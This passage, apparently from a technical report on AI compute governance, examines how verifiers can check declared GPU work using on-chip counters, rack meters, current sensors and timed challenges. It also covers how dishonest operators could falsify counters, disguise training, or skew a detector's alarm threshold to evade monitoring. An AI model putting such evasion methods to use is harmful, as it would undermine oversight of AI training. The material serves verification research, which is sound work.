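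The 43–87% in the last row may be too favourable to the verifier, because the researchers had already trained the classifier on other disguises from the same round, whose designers also knew how the classifier worked. The previous version of the classifier detected as little as 6% of the disguised training when it was first tested on these disguises. That is closer to what a verifier would face if an operator had obtained a copy of the classifier and nobody had noticed yet. Once the classifier had been trained on a particular disguise, it detected that disguise every time, but this helps only if someone discovers the disguise by other means.

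Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to remain useful as disguises improve, because the backward pass means training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference. Using this difference to detect training requires a token count, which none of the nine readings provides. A chip running inference on three times as many tokens as a training chip can use the same amount of energy.

If the operator has to declare the number of tokens, the threefold difference can be used to check the report. Suppose an A100 trains in fp16 at 1.6 pJ per operation, but the operator declares inference on the same number of tokens. The declared work needs only a third of the operations, so the measured energy works out to 4.8 pJ per operation, more than twice the fp16 maximum of 2.19 pJ for arithmetic-heavy work. To make the report consistent, the operator would also have to triple the declared tokens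 or claim that memory speed limited the job.

### Prediction and consistency checking

Neither experiment tested cross-checking counters. The V100 estimator predicted a number from the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier predicted a category. A consistency check tests a number that somebody has already reported, so a reading that doesn't improve a prediction can still be valuable for the check.

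Suppose that in honest jobs the memory bytes always lie within 5% of a fixed multiple of the energy. If the energy reading is genuine, adding the bytes to the estimator would barely improve its estimate of the operation count. But if the operator cuts the reported energy by 20% and leaves the bytes alone, the bytes per joule rise by 25%, five times the honest variation. The verifier can detect the false energy reading this way because bytes and energy track each other so closely in honest jobs.

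NVLink traffic on the V100s shows how this could work. For a model with P parameters, each training step takes about 6P operations per token. When two GPUs average their updates and store each value in two bytes, each GPU sends about 2P bytes per step. The number of parameters cancels out:

operations per byte sent = 6P × tokens per step / 2P = 3 × tokens per step

With a batch of 16 sequences of 512 tokens, each GPU processes 8,192 tokens per step, so an honest report should show about 24,600 operations per byte sent. If the operator halves the reported operation count and leaves the link traffic unchanged, the ratio falls to about 12,300, which contradicts the declared batch size. The linear estimator couldn't use this relation because it used link bytes only to subtract a small amount of energy.

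The operator could respond by declaring half the batch size. But a smaller batch would also change the expected memory traffic, and re-running a few steps could test the declared size directly. The check therefore depends on the declared program and would need a different formula for each way of dividing a model among chips.

The V100 results allow a rough estimate of what one check could catch. A verifier with a genuine power reading could estimate the number of operations from it and raise an alarm when the estimate is too far above the declared count. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a median error of 12.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19%. To keep false alarms at 1%, the verifier has to tolerate estimates up to 45% above the declared count.

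| Estimator | Cut in declared operations that the check catches half the time | Cut that it catches nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three inputs (15.1% median error) | 34% | 53% |
| Power alone (12.9%) | 31% | 48% |
| Neural network (10.4%) | 26% | 41% |

This calculation assumes that the operator changes only the declared count and runs an ordinary job. Disguising the job as well would hide more work, and the neural network would probably lose its advantage. Even with ordinary jobs, an estimator that looks fairly accurate misses half of the reports that leave out a quarter of the work.

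Rahman and Tajdari did compare one pair of readings that should agree. For 49 runs on a desktop computer, they recorded both the power reported by the GPU and the power measured by a plug at the wall. In ordinary jobs, wall power was about 0.97 times the GPU's reading plus 76 watts for the rest of the computer, with a typical scatter of 38 watts from second to second. Four kinds of disguise broke this pattern by keeping the computer's main processor busy with work that the GPU's own readings could not show. The extra work raised the gap between the two readings to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary machine learning and scientific jobs.

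This accidentally demonstrated cross-checking, with real power use and no false readings. A GPU that reported 150 watts less than it drew would produce a similar gap. The same check would miss a reading falsified by 20 watts in any single second, but averaging over a longer period might reveal it if the rest of the computer drew steady power.

### An experiment with altered counters

Both experiments assume that the readings are genuine. The V100 researcher's rules forbade the attacker from interfering with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that against an operator who owns the hardware, their results hold only if the chip is protected against altered readings, substituted telemetry and modified monitoring software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the same weakness in their approach, because the operator controls the software that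 reads the counters. An operator who can change those values can send the verifier a recording of ordinary inference instead of disguising the work.

Some researchers try to do without these counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that the chip and its host computer may both be untrustworthy, and looks for signs of activity in how long computations and memory accesses take. This method could show a verifier that a chip is busy, but it does not test whether reported totals are false.

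An experiment to measure how well the checks detect altered counters would be fairly simple, because the experimenter could alter the numbers after the jobs had finished. The experimenter would run known jobs on trusted GPUs, record the operations, issuing cycles, memory bytes, link bytes and energy for each, and calculate the true operation count from the matrix sizes. The jobs should include legitimate causes of unusual readings, such as recomputation, idle time, different clock speeds and programs limited by memory speed. Otherwise the checks would look stricter than they could be in practice.

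A verifier would use some of the recordings to set the normal range for each relation at a fixed false-alarm rate. Testing that rate requires many different workloads, because repeated runs of the same job tend to produce the same errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the verifier would need about 300 independent honest workloads with no alarms, while the V100 experiment had 88.

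The experimenter would then reduce the operation count in the remaining recordings by, say, 10%, 25%, 50% or 80%, and adjust some of the other counters to match. One simulated forger would know nothing about the checks, and another would know every relation the verifier uses. The experiment would measure the share of false reports detected for each size of reduction and each set of counters the operator controls.

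According to the theory from electricity grids, a verifier who knows all the coefficients exactly should get two independent checks from five counters, because the counters depend on only three unknowns (operations, memory bytes and link bytes).

| Counters the operator can alter | Possible sets | Sets that can hide a large cut in operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
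| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Each successful set contains the operation and cycle counters, because those two have to agree, and at least one other counter to account for the energy. If the additional counter is a byte counter, the chip's bandwidth limits how far the report can be falsified.

With three altered counters, seven of the ten possible sets should in theory be detected, but an operator would choose one of the three that evade detection. An average over all the sets would therefore be misleading on its own, and the experiment should also report the detection rate for the set that is hardest to detect. If the operator controls all five counters and chooses values that match a plausible honest job, the detection rate should fall to roughly the false-alarm rate.

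Real coefficients are uncertain, so smaller falsifications will pass the check with fewer altered counters. In the earlier A100 example, changing only the operation and cycle counts would hide up to 27% of the work, even with a genuine energy reading. The experiment would measure how much of that margin remains across many kinds of honest work, and how much of it a memory or link counter removes.

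Research on industrial plants suggests that the number of channels matters in practice too. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) found that the fewer sensors attackers controlled, the less successful they were at hiding from a monitor.

The experiment could not show how many counters a real operator can alter. A modified driver can alter all of them, so the bottom row of the table is the realistic case for current GPUs.

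## Meters outside the chip as an independent check

A power meter on the supply cable can be independent of the operator in a way that a sixth counter on the chip can't, because the meter's reading doesn't have to pass through the chip, the firmware or the driver. If the operator multiplies every counter by 0.8, the meter still records the full energy, and the reported energy is a fifth lower than the meter's figure. The verifier compares the two energy figures directly, so this check doesn't require knowing how many joules an operation uses.

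A meter outside the chip is independent only if the operator can't alter its readings before they reach the verifier. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured the power of a server with eight H100s at the power strips in its rack, which sent their readings over the data centre's network to management software. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) took a server's total power from a small management computer on its motherboard. An operator could alter either reading in software. The verifier therefore has to own the meter and read it directly, which makes its output one of the protected readings that the grid results show are needed.

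An operator could also route power around the meter. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose tamper-evident casings and cameras for the meters, and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They also suggest checking the readings against the building's cooling equipment and heat output, because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat.

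### How accurate a GPU's own power reading is

Recent Nvidia GPUs calculate their current from the voltage across a shunt resistor, a small resistor in the supply line. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour compared these readings with an external meter on the cards available to them. Most errors were within 5% of the reading, which is 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts, whereas Nvidia's documentation gives a fixed margin of 5 watts.

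Each card's error is steady. The reported power rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the true power, but the slope differed between cards, even of the same model. A verifier could therefore compare a card with an external meter once and then correct its later readings.

The gaps in the A100's sampling cause larger errors. When Yang and colleagues ran a load that switched between high and low power in a 100-millisecond cycle, the same length as the sensor's own cycle, the energy estimates had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays to shift the load's timing brought this below 5%. In principle, a dishonest operator could try several timings for the bursts in a job and keep the one with the lowest reading, without changing the driver.

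Altering the resistor is a cruder method. Overclocking enthusiasts already short it out, which makes the sensor read low and lets the card draw more than its power limit allows. All software that relies on the sensor then reports the wrong number. A meter on the cable would expose either method.

Newer comparisons cover fewer cards. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source external meter, notes that Nvidia's built-in readings still refresh only about ten times a second. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter on the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. At the test's settings, the meter's stated accuracy works out to within about 9 watts for a server drawing 3 kW, or 0.3%. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares on-chip, off-chip and whole-server readings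 on AMD's MI250X and MI300.

In Rahman and Tajdari's wall-plug test, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each watt the GPU reported. They take this as confirmation that the GPU tracks its own power accurately. But a power supply loses some energy, so wall power should rise by more than 1 watt for each watt reported by an accurate GPU. Either the GPU over-reported by several percent, or the rest of the computer drew less when the GPU drew more. A verifier would need to know which explanation is correct before applying the formula to another machine.

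### From chip totals to a rack meter

To compare the two levels, the verifier has to account for everything else in the rack:

rack energy = GPU energy + processor and memory energy + other energy

The last term covers fans, voltage conversion losses, storage and the motherboard, and *Where Does the Energy Go?* calculates it by subtraction. A verifier would estimate the last two terms, subtract them from the rack reading and compare the remainder with the energy the GPUs reported.

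Measurements by Latif and colleagues show how large these terms are. Their eight-GPU server drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a model based on Llama 2 13B. A stress test of the GPUs alone drew 7.97 kW, and loading the host processors as well raised this to 8.43 kW. The manufacturer's rating is 10.2 kW, so a verifier who used it would expect 29% more power than the training job drew.

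Suppose 1,000 H100s in 125 such servers are training at close to 700 watts each, so the GPUs draw about 700 kW in total, and the rack meters read 990 kW. The smallest false report the verifier can detect depends on how much of the remaining 290 kW is uncertain.

Errors in the chips' sensors mostly cancel if they are independent. If a card's error is equally likely to lie anywhere within 5% either way, its standard deviation is 2.9%. Twice the standard deviation of the average over 1,000 cards is

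2 × 2.9% / √1,000 = 0.18%

or about 1.3 kW. Yang and colleagues caution that the errors are not guaranteed to average out. If every card read 5% low, perhaps because the resistors came from one batch, the error would be 35 kW.

The host processors are a bigger problem. Their load can change a server's power by 0.46 kW, or 57.5 kW across 125 servers. This uncertainty doesn't cancel out across servers, because the operator can keep the load low in every server and claim that it was high.

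Suppose also that the rack meters are accurate to 0.5%, or 5 kW, and that a supervised test has established the fan power and conversion losses. Adding the uncertainties together gives the amount of missing energy that the verifier has to tolerate:

| Chip sensors | Processor load | Unexplained power to tolerate | Share of GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| May all be wrong by 5% in the same direction | Unknown | 97 kW | 14% |
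| Errors are independent | Unknown | 64 kW | 9% |
| Errors are independent | Known to within a tenth of its range | 12 kW | 1.7% |

With good information about the processors, the smallest detectable discrepancy is therefore about 12 kW, the power of 17 GPUs. An operator who multiplied every counter by 0.8 would leave 140 kW unexplained, which is detectable in all three cases. A factor of 0.95 would leave 35 kW unexplained, which is detectable only in the last case. These thresholds depend on the supervised test staying valid. If fan power and conversion losses later drifted by 1% of the rack total, the lowest threshold would rise from 12 to 22 kW, or 3% of GPU power.

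A meter for the whole building also includes cooling and power distribution. If these added between 20% and 25% to the racks' power, depending on the weather, the verifier would have to tolerate another 50 kW of discrepancy, or 7% of GPU power. But Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might cover an entire data centre, while precise readings for each chip may require a redesigned server and thousands of sensors. Enskat and Wiesner also warn that external meters do not scale easily to large clusters. Rack meters are a compromise between building and chip meters. They are more useful when cooling is powered separately from the servers, as in Latif and colleagues' data centre, where the cooling unit on the rack door had its own power strip.

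A rack meter can also test an operator's claim that every counter is low because the chips were switched off. A server that is off should draw almost nothing, whereas this server drew 1.86 kW when idle and more than four times as much when training.

Once the energy figures agree, the verifier can trust the energy total, but Kimpson and colleagues' A100 tests show that many different operation counts are consistent with the same total.

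### Three methods of compute accounting

Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" to mean checking that declared work accounts for nearly all the computation a data centre performed. They propose three ways to do this with sensors outside the chip, all of which assume that the verifier has separately confirmed the declared work, for instance by re-executing parts of it.

| Method | What the verifier measures | How much of it the declared work explains |
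|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours that chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation) |
| Estimate operations from power | Hardware operations, calculated from energy | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated work |
| Match power patterns | Hours that chips were active | Hours in which the power pattern fits a declared job |

A verifier that assumes the work ran efficiently needs only a count of active chip-hours, but the result depends heavily on the utilisation it assumes. A thousand H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation and the operator secretly reaches 50%, the declared work can take 576,000 chip-hours and still appear to account for all 720,000. The other 144,000 are enough for 2.6×10^23 hidden operations. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator reaches only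 40%, a fifth of the chip-hours look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

Estimating operations from power is the only one of the three methods that produces an operation count. The verifier multiplies the chips' power P at each moment by e, the number of operations they get from each joule, and adds up the results:

N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

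Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to model e with small errors for a given type of work. The 2026 measurements on the A100 are less encouraging, since changing only the data changed e by nearly a factor of two. The allowance for repeated work is also contentious, because an operator can hide training inside it. Allowing no repetition would prevent this but make honest training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference doesn't normally repeat operations.

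Even with an accurate model of e, a meter reading might fit more than one job. Suppose the energy used by one server fits either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the energy used by a second server fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. Both declarations would agree with the meters. Baker and colleagues would reject a set of declarations if another set that fits the same readings would show more work on both jobs.

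Matching power patterns doesn't require converting joules into operations. But an operator might find a way to complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern, which would free chip time for other work.

### Identifying work from a GPU's supply current

The 2026 experiments with outside sensors mostly concern pattern matching or the simpler task of recognising training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in a cable's magnetic field, on the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples per second. The traces covered 17 open language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU.

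Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It recognised training mainly by the optimiser update, the point at the end of each step when the chip rewrites the model's parameters. Memory speed limits the update, so power briefly dips. Keeping only one sample in 256 made little difference, which suggests that a much slower and cheaper sensor would be enough.

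The researchers then recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. Tested on each disguise after learning from the others, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters, and scatters the brief updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. A separate rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they could detect a new one.

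Kimpson used the same kind of coil on an H200 but built the detector only from recordings of the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of training. The experiment used a small language model with 168 million parameters and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden by five kinds of disguise. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

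The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm occurred during the 8.35 hours of idle time, and at that rate 1,000 idle GPUs would set off about 120 alarms an hour. The test also included less than half an hour of declared inference, which produced no alarms but was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour on each GPU.

The method also depends on the verifier getting a complete and honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the detector and another to set its alarm threshold. When both sets lacked idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, so the verifier would know something was wrong. When only the training set lacked idle time, the unfamiliar idle pattern pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms.

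An operator could cause the same silent failure on purpose. Kimpson set the threshold so that about 5% of the windows in the second set would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 340 honest ones raised the threshold into the range of the training scores. The monitor then missed every window of the hardest case, in which training and inference shared the GPU at full speed. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work in a routine test. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and test the monitor with hidden training that closely resembles declared work.

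### Finding a training run in a building's power

Sensors on every GPU would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether one meter could detect training in a whole facility. In large training runs, chips compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, and power draw rises and falls with this cycle. The cycle's timing drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the researchers adapted a tracking method from sonar. The method divides a recording into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frame's frequencies, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from frame to frame.

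The tracker was tested on simulated power readings, with the main job using 90% of the total and eight smaller training jobs in the background. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms on 1% of recordings in which the main job was inference. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. Latif and colleagues' rack data came at one-minute intervals, so ordinary data-centre monitoring could be good enough for measuring total energy but too infrequent for this test.

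The researchers simulated eight disguises. Only varying the amount of work between updates hid most of the five-minute recordings, and then only in extreme forms. It didn't slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. The researchers measured the cost by training a model with 30 million parameters:

| Form of disguise | Five-minute recordings it hides | Extra compute to reach the same loss | Runs caught within a day |
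|---|---|---|---|
| Work varies, with larger steps on average | 55% | 267% | 100% |
| Work varies, with the average step unchanged | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The last column allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. Watching for longer would not necessarily catch the remaining 13%, because for some timings the test gains no evidence on average. If the 93% overhead also applied to frontier models, an operator would need 1.93×10^25 operations to match a normal run of 10^25. But one small model is weak evidence that it does, and nobody has yet checked the simulated inference against real facility measurements.

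A large battery between the chips and the meter could also erase the rhythm by supplying power during the peaks and recharging during the dips. The researchers did not simulate this, but they suggest placing a meter on the chips' side of the battery or on the battery itself. The facility meter's energy total would still include everything the chips used, plus the battery's losses, unless the operator charged the battery elsewhere.

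### From the kind of work to the amount

These experiments help check the type of workload stated in a compute report, but not the amount of compute. Both coils respond only to changes in current, so they cannot measure a steady draw, and neither setup measured voltage. The detectors also ignore signal strength. They could therefore recognise training perfectly without measuring the energy used, let alone counting operations.

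An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the GPU did something undeclared, not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. The facility tracker responds to any load that has a similar rhythm, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham acknowledge that judging the size of a run would require measuring energy.

An energy meter alone can't establish how many operations the chips performed. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier for 200 passes through the same data, once with 512 images per batch and once with 4,096. The run with small batches used 123 kWh and the run with large ones used 30 kWh, although the algorithm required the same arithmetic in both. A verifier who knew that both jobs were training, and knew their exact energy use, could still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of four.

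If the verifier recognises the work and also knows the program, it can work out an operation count. Suppose the current matches a declared training job for a whole month, with no sign of anything else. The verifier can calculate the job's operations from the model and the data, and re-execute a sample to see how many chip-hours the job should take. This is the pattern-matching form of compute accounting, and it doesn't depend on the energy of each operation. The remaining risk is that a faster job could produce the same pattern. Kimpson's experiment didn't test for this, and it covered only one small model on one GPU.

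### Testing a chip with timed challenges

A verifier can also give the chip a task and time how long it takes to answer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues propose sending the GPU a puzzle that contains fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. If a hidden job is using the chip, the correct answer should arrive late.

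They use four kinds of puzzle, because a hidden job may leave some parts of the chip free:

| Puzzle | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Searching for an input with a rare hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) | Parallel computing and memory |
| A long chain of squarings, each needing the previous result | Uninterrupted sequential work |
| Multiplying large random matrices | Tensor cores |
| Hashing data that should be in the GPU's memory | Whether the data is really there |

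Unlike the power patterns, the matrix puzzle involves a known number of operations. At peak fp16 speed, an A100 needs at least one second for 3.12×10^14 of them. If a hidden job uses half the chip's throughput, the answer should take at least two seconds. The verifier can test the result by checking random combinations of rows and columns, without repeating the whole multiplication.

An operator could pause the hidden job whenever a puzzle arrived. With a one-second puzzle each minute, the job would lose less than 2% of its time. The memory puzzle makes pausing take longer, because a large hidden job may have to move its data off the card and back. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as signs of activity, not as proof. An operator could also cheat by sending the puzzle to another GPU, though they expect the extra delay to make that difficult.

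The puzzles limit hidden work only while they run. If they fill a tenth of each hour, up to 90% of the chip's capacity remains available for other work. They therefore best suit chips that the operator has declared idle, where they can run for hours without delaying legitimate work, though they still use electricity.

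## What several counters reveal about a developer's work

A developer who reports honestly may still object to the meters, because the readings also reveal details of its work. O'Gara and colleagues list privacy among the requirements for any chip-based mechanism. They want to protect companies' trade secrets and warn that careless designs could help governments with surveillance. A compute report contains only totals, with no code, text or parameters, but three totals can be enough to work out a model's size and how much data the developer trained it on.

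### From totals to a model's size

Suppose a developer trains a secret model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes a million steps on 2,000 GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. At the end of each step, the GPUs average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter.

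GPUs often do this in a ring. Each one cuts its gradients into G pieces, where G is the number of GPUs. It passes one piece to its neighbour in each of G − 1 rounds while the sums build up, and one in each of another G − 1 rounds while the finished averages go around. In total, each GPU sends

2 × (G − 1)/G × size of the gradients

The two V100s described earlier each sent the gradients once, but with 2,000 GPUs, each GPU sends them almost twice. At two bytes each, 70 billion gradients are 140 GB, so each GPU sends about 280 GB per step and 2.8×10^17 bytes over the whole run.

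The compute report gives that figure for each GPU, and 6.3×10^24 operations for the cluster. The verifier also needs the number of steps. The operator may have declared it, but the verifier might also be able to count the steps from the rhythm of the cluster's power draw. Every parameter accounts for four link bytes per step (two bytes, sent twice), so

parameters = 2.8×10^17 / (10^6 × 4) = 70 billion

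tokens = 6.3×10^24 / (6 × 70 billion) = 15 trillion

A ratio of 214 tokens per parameter suggests that the developer spent more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, which a competitor would find useful to know.

Real training runs are harder to interpret. An 80 GB GPU can't hold 140 GB of parameters, so the developer must split the model across several. In sharded training, each GPU stores a fraction of the parameters and collects the rest from the others when it needs them. If the GPUs exchange parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and then combine their gradients, each sends about 3 × 140 = 420 GB per step. The table shows what a verifier would infer by applying the two formulas above regardless of how the developer trained. The true values in every row are 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

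| How the developer trained | Link bytes per GPU per step | Parameters inferred | Tokens inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy on every GPU | 280 GB | 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| Full copy, repeating the forward pass | 280 GB | 70 billion | 20 trillion |
| Sharded | 420 GB | 105 billion | 10 trillion |
| Mixture of experts with 10 billion active parameters | 280 GB | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion |

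The sharded estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.5, but a verifier who realises that a full copy would not fit in memory can correct it. Traffic is harder to predict in other arrangements. If the GPUs process each step in several smaller batches, they may have to collect the parameters again for each batch. If the developer also splits individual matrices across GPUs, the traffic depends on the model's width, its number of layers and the amount of text. Developers usually keep that traffic inside a server, so separate counters for links within and between servers would make the inference easier.

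Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters (the active ones), are the most difficult case. If every GPU holds a full copy of the model, the link traffic depends on all the parameters, but the number of operations depends only on the active ones. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which NVIDIA uses in one of its benchmarks, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, so the second formula would put its training tokens about 23 times too low. Developers also tend to place different experts on different GPUs, which then exchange tokens as well as gradients, so the first formula fails too.

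### What ratios reveal

The operation count above fits both a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens and one with 700 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The link total gives only the number of parameters multiplied by the number of steps. Dividing the operation count by the link total cancels both the parameters and the steps. When every GPU holds a full copy of the model, as on the V100s, the ratio depends only on b, the number of tokens each GPU processes per step. Here the ratio is 1.5 × b instead of 3 × b because each GPU sends the gradients twice.

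In the example, each GPU executes 3.15×10^21 operations and sends 2.8×10^17 bytes. The ratio is 11,250, so b is 7,500. The verifier learns how the developer batched the data without knowing the model's size or the number of steps.

| Readings combined | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| Operations and issuing cycles | Numeric format |
| Operations and energy | Likely numeric format |
| Operations and memory bytes | Roughly how many users a chip is generating text for at once |
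| Operations and link bytes | Tokens per GPU per step |
| Link bytes and steps | Number of parameters |
| Operations, link bytes and steps | Parameters and training tokens |

Of the pairs, link bytes and steps reveal the most about a training run. For a model in service, the memory counter can be just as revealing if an outsider combines it with public information. Suppose a service runs one model on eight GPUs and each user receives 50 tokens a second, a rate that anyone with an account can measure. If each GPU reads 875 GB per second from memory, the eight together read 140 GB in the time each user receives one token, enough for 70 billion two-byte parameters. This estimate is too high if the GPUs also read a lot of stored conversation, and too low if the service produces several tokens for each user per pass.

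Cross-checking leaks information about the developer's work because the verifier tests linked counters by estimating the state of the training run, much as a grid's control room tests its meters by estimating the state of the grid. Some counters disclose more than others. A count of issuing cycles adds a strong check but reveals little beyond the numeric format, because it mostly repeats what the operation count shows. Byte counters reveal new facts about the developer's model.

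A developer may therefore want to release operations, cycles and energy but keep the byte totals secret. This works if the verifier can trust the cycle counter. If the energy meter is the only trusted reading, the operator can underreport operations and attribute the energy they used to memory traffic. This hid up to 78% of the work in the earlier A100 example. A person or system then has to check the byte totals, even if the verifier never sees them.

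### Evidence from real GPUs

*Wave* (2026), a system for checking which model a cloud company is running, deliberately uses this kind of inference. It relies on performance counters, which record events inside the chip in much finer detail than a compute report would. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it reads 24 of them for each kernel (a small program that the GPU runs) and identifies types of inference with 87–93% accuracy.

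The software published with *Wave* tests claims about a model's size. To check a claimed minimum, it searches for a model below that size that would fit the counter readings. The search should find none if the claim is 25% below the true size, but at least one if the claim is 25% above it, which disproves the claim. A similar test checks a claimed maximum, including cases where the operator disguises the model's size by splitting its layers into smaller multiplications. The tests cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of GPU, though the disguised cases use layers only 1,024 numbers wide, far narrower than in a frontier model. The aim is clearly to establish a model's size to within about a quarter without access to its parameters.

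Collecting these readings is slow. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200–5,300%, so an hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours. Most of that delay comes from the profiler, the software that collects the counts. A meter built into the chip could keep running totals with almost no delay, which would also make it easy for anyone studying a competitor to collect them. But daily totals contain far less detail than separate counts for each kernel, so *Wave*'s accuracy doesn't carry over to them.

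Researchers knew about such leaks before anyone proposed metering training runs. *InferNet* (2023) infers a neural network's architecture from aggregate GPU profiles, so adding readings together does not necessarily hide the design. It cites earlier attacks such as *Leaky DNN*, which exploited how a shared GPU switches between programs. Power meters can also leak information about the design. Rahman and Tajdari cite Maia and colleagues (2022), who recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

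### Are the readings private?

Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless describe their nine built-in readings as "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving. Their monitor never accesses the model's weights, training data, application code or hyperparameters (settings such as model size and batch size).

The claim holds up well for the weights and the data, because the reports are too small to reconstruct either. If 2,000 chips each report five totals a day, at eight bytes per total, the reports come to about 7 MB over three months. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, and its training data would take up far more.

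The claim is much weaker for hyperparameters. The worked inference recovers the model's size, batch size and token count without access to any of them. Rahman and Tajdari's readings are safer than the five counters because they include neither operations nor link traffic. Memory in use still limits the model's possible size, since a GPU with 60 GB in use can't be holding more than 30 billion two-byte parameters. The researchers also suggest strengthening the monitor with readings of tensor-core activity and NVLink throughput, which would come close to supplying the operation and link totals that the worked inference needs.

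One feature of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might reduce the leak. The stage that separates training from inference uses only changes in power, memory and clock speed over time, not their absolute levels. They designed it this way so that an operator could not fool it by imitating another chip's levels, but it also means a monitor could withhold those levels from the verifier at this stage.

How much the leak matters depends on who receives the report. A provider that uses the European Commission's architecture method has to calculate its compute from parameters and tokens, and Erben and colleagues want regulators to collect that estimate alongside the hardware one. A regulator who did so would learn little from the worked inference, but an inspector from a rival country would learn much more, as would a competitor who saw leaked reports.

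### Counters under confidential computing

Nvidia treats performance counters as a possible leak. Its GPUs offer a confidential computing mode that lets a customer run work on somebody else's machine without the owner seeing it. The chip encrypts the data it exchanges with the host, runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and gives the customer an attestation of this. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that the full confidential mode disables the performance counters because an observer could use them to infer what the device is doing. The management computer on a server's motherboard can normally read the counters too, but in this mode the GPU gives it only basic information about the card's health.

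The mode with the strongest guarantees about the chip makes the counters unavailable, which is a problem for a verifier. Nvidia provides a development mode that keeps the encryption and reopens the counters, and the attestation shows when it is on. A verifier could require this mode, but a customer with secrets to protect could reasonably refuse. The mode also opens the counters to the developer's profiling tools, so the readings would pass through software that the party under inspection controls.

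Confidential mode protects the customer from the machine's owner, but a meter has to protect the verifier from both. This requires a third mode in addition to the two that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. In it, the firmware would read the counters, hide them from the customer and the owner, and release only a signed total or the result of a check.

Link traffic is harder to conceal. Hopper GPUs leave NVLink traffic unencrypted in their eight-GPU confidential mode, while the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. But encryption doesn't normally hide how many bytes cross a link, so a device on the link could still count them.

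The conflict will probably affect more clusters as confidential computing spreads. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic lists disabled counters among the properties of a secure environment. NVIDIA reports that confidential mode has little effect on inference speed on Blackwell Ultra chips. If so, developers have little reason to leave it off. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending the protection across racks of 72 GPUs in the Vera Rubin generation.

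Outside confidential mode, the driver denies ordinary users access to the counters by default for security reasons, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*. An administrator can change this setting, and an operator who owns the machine is its administrator. The default therefore protects tenants from one another but does not restrict a dishonest operator.

### Releasing less precise totals

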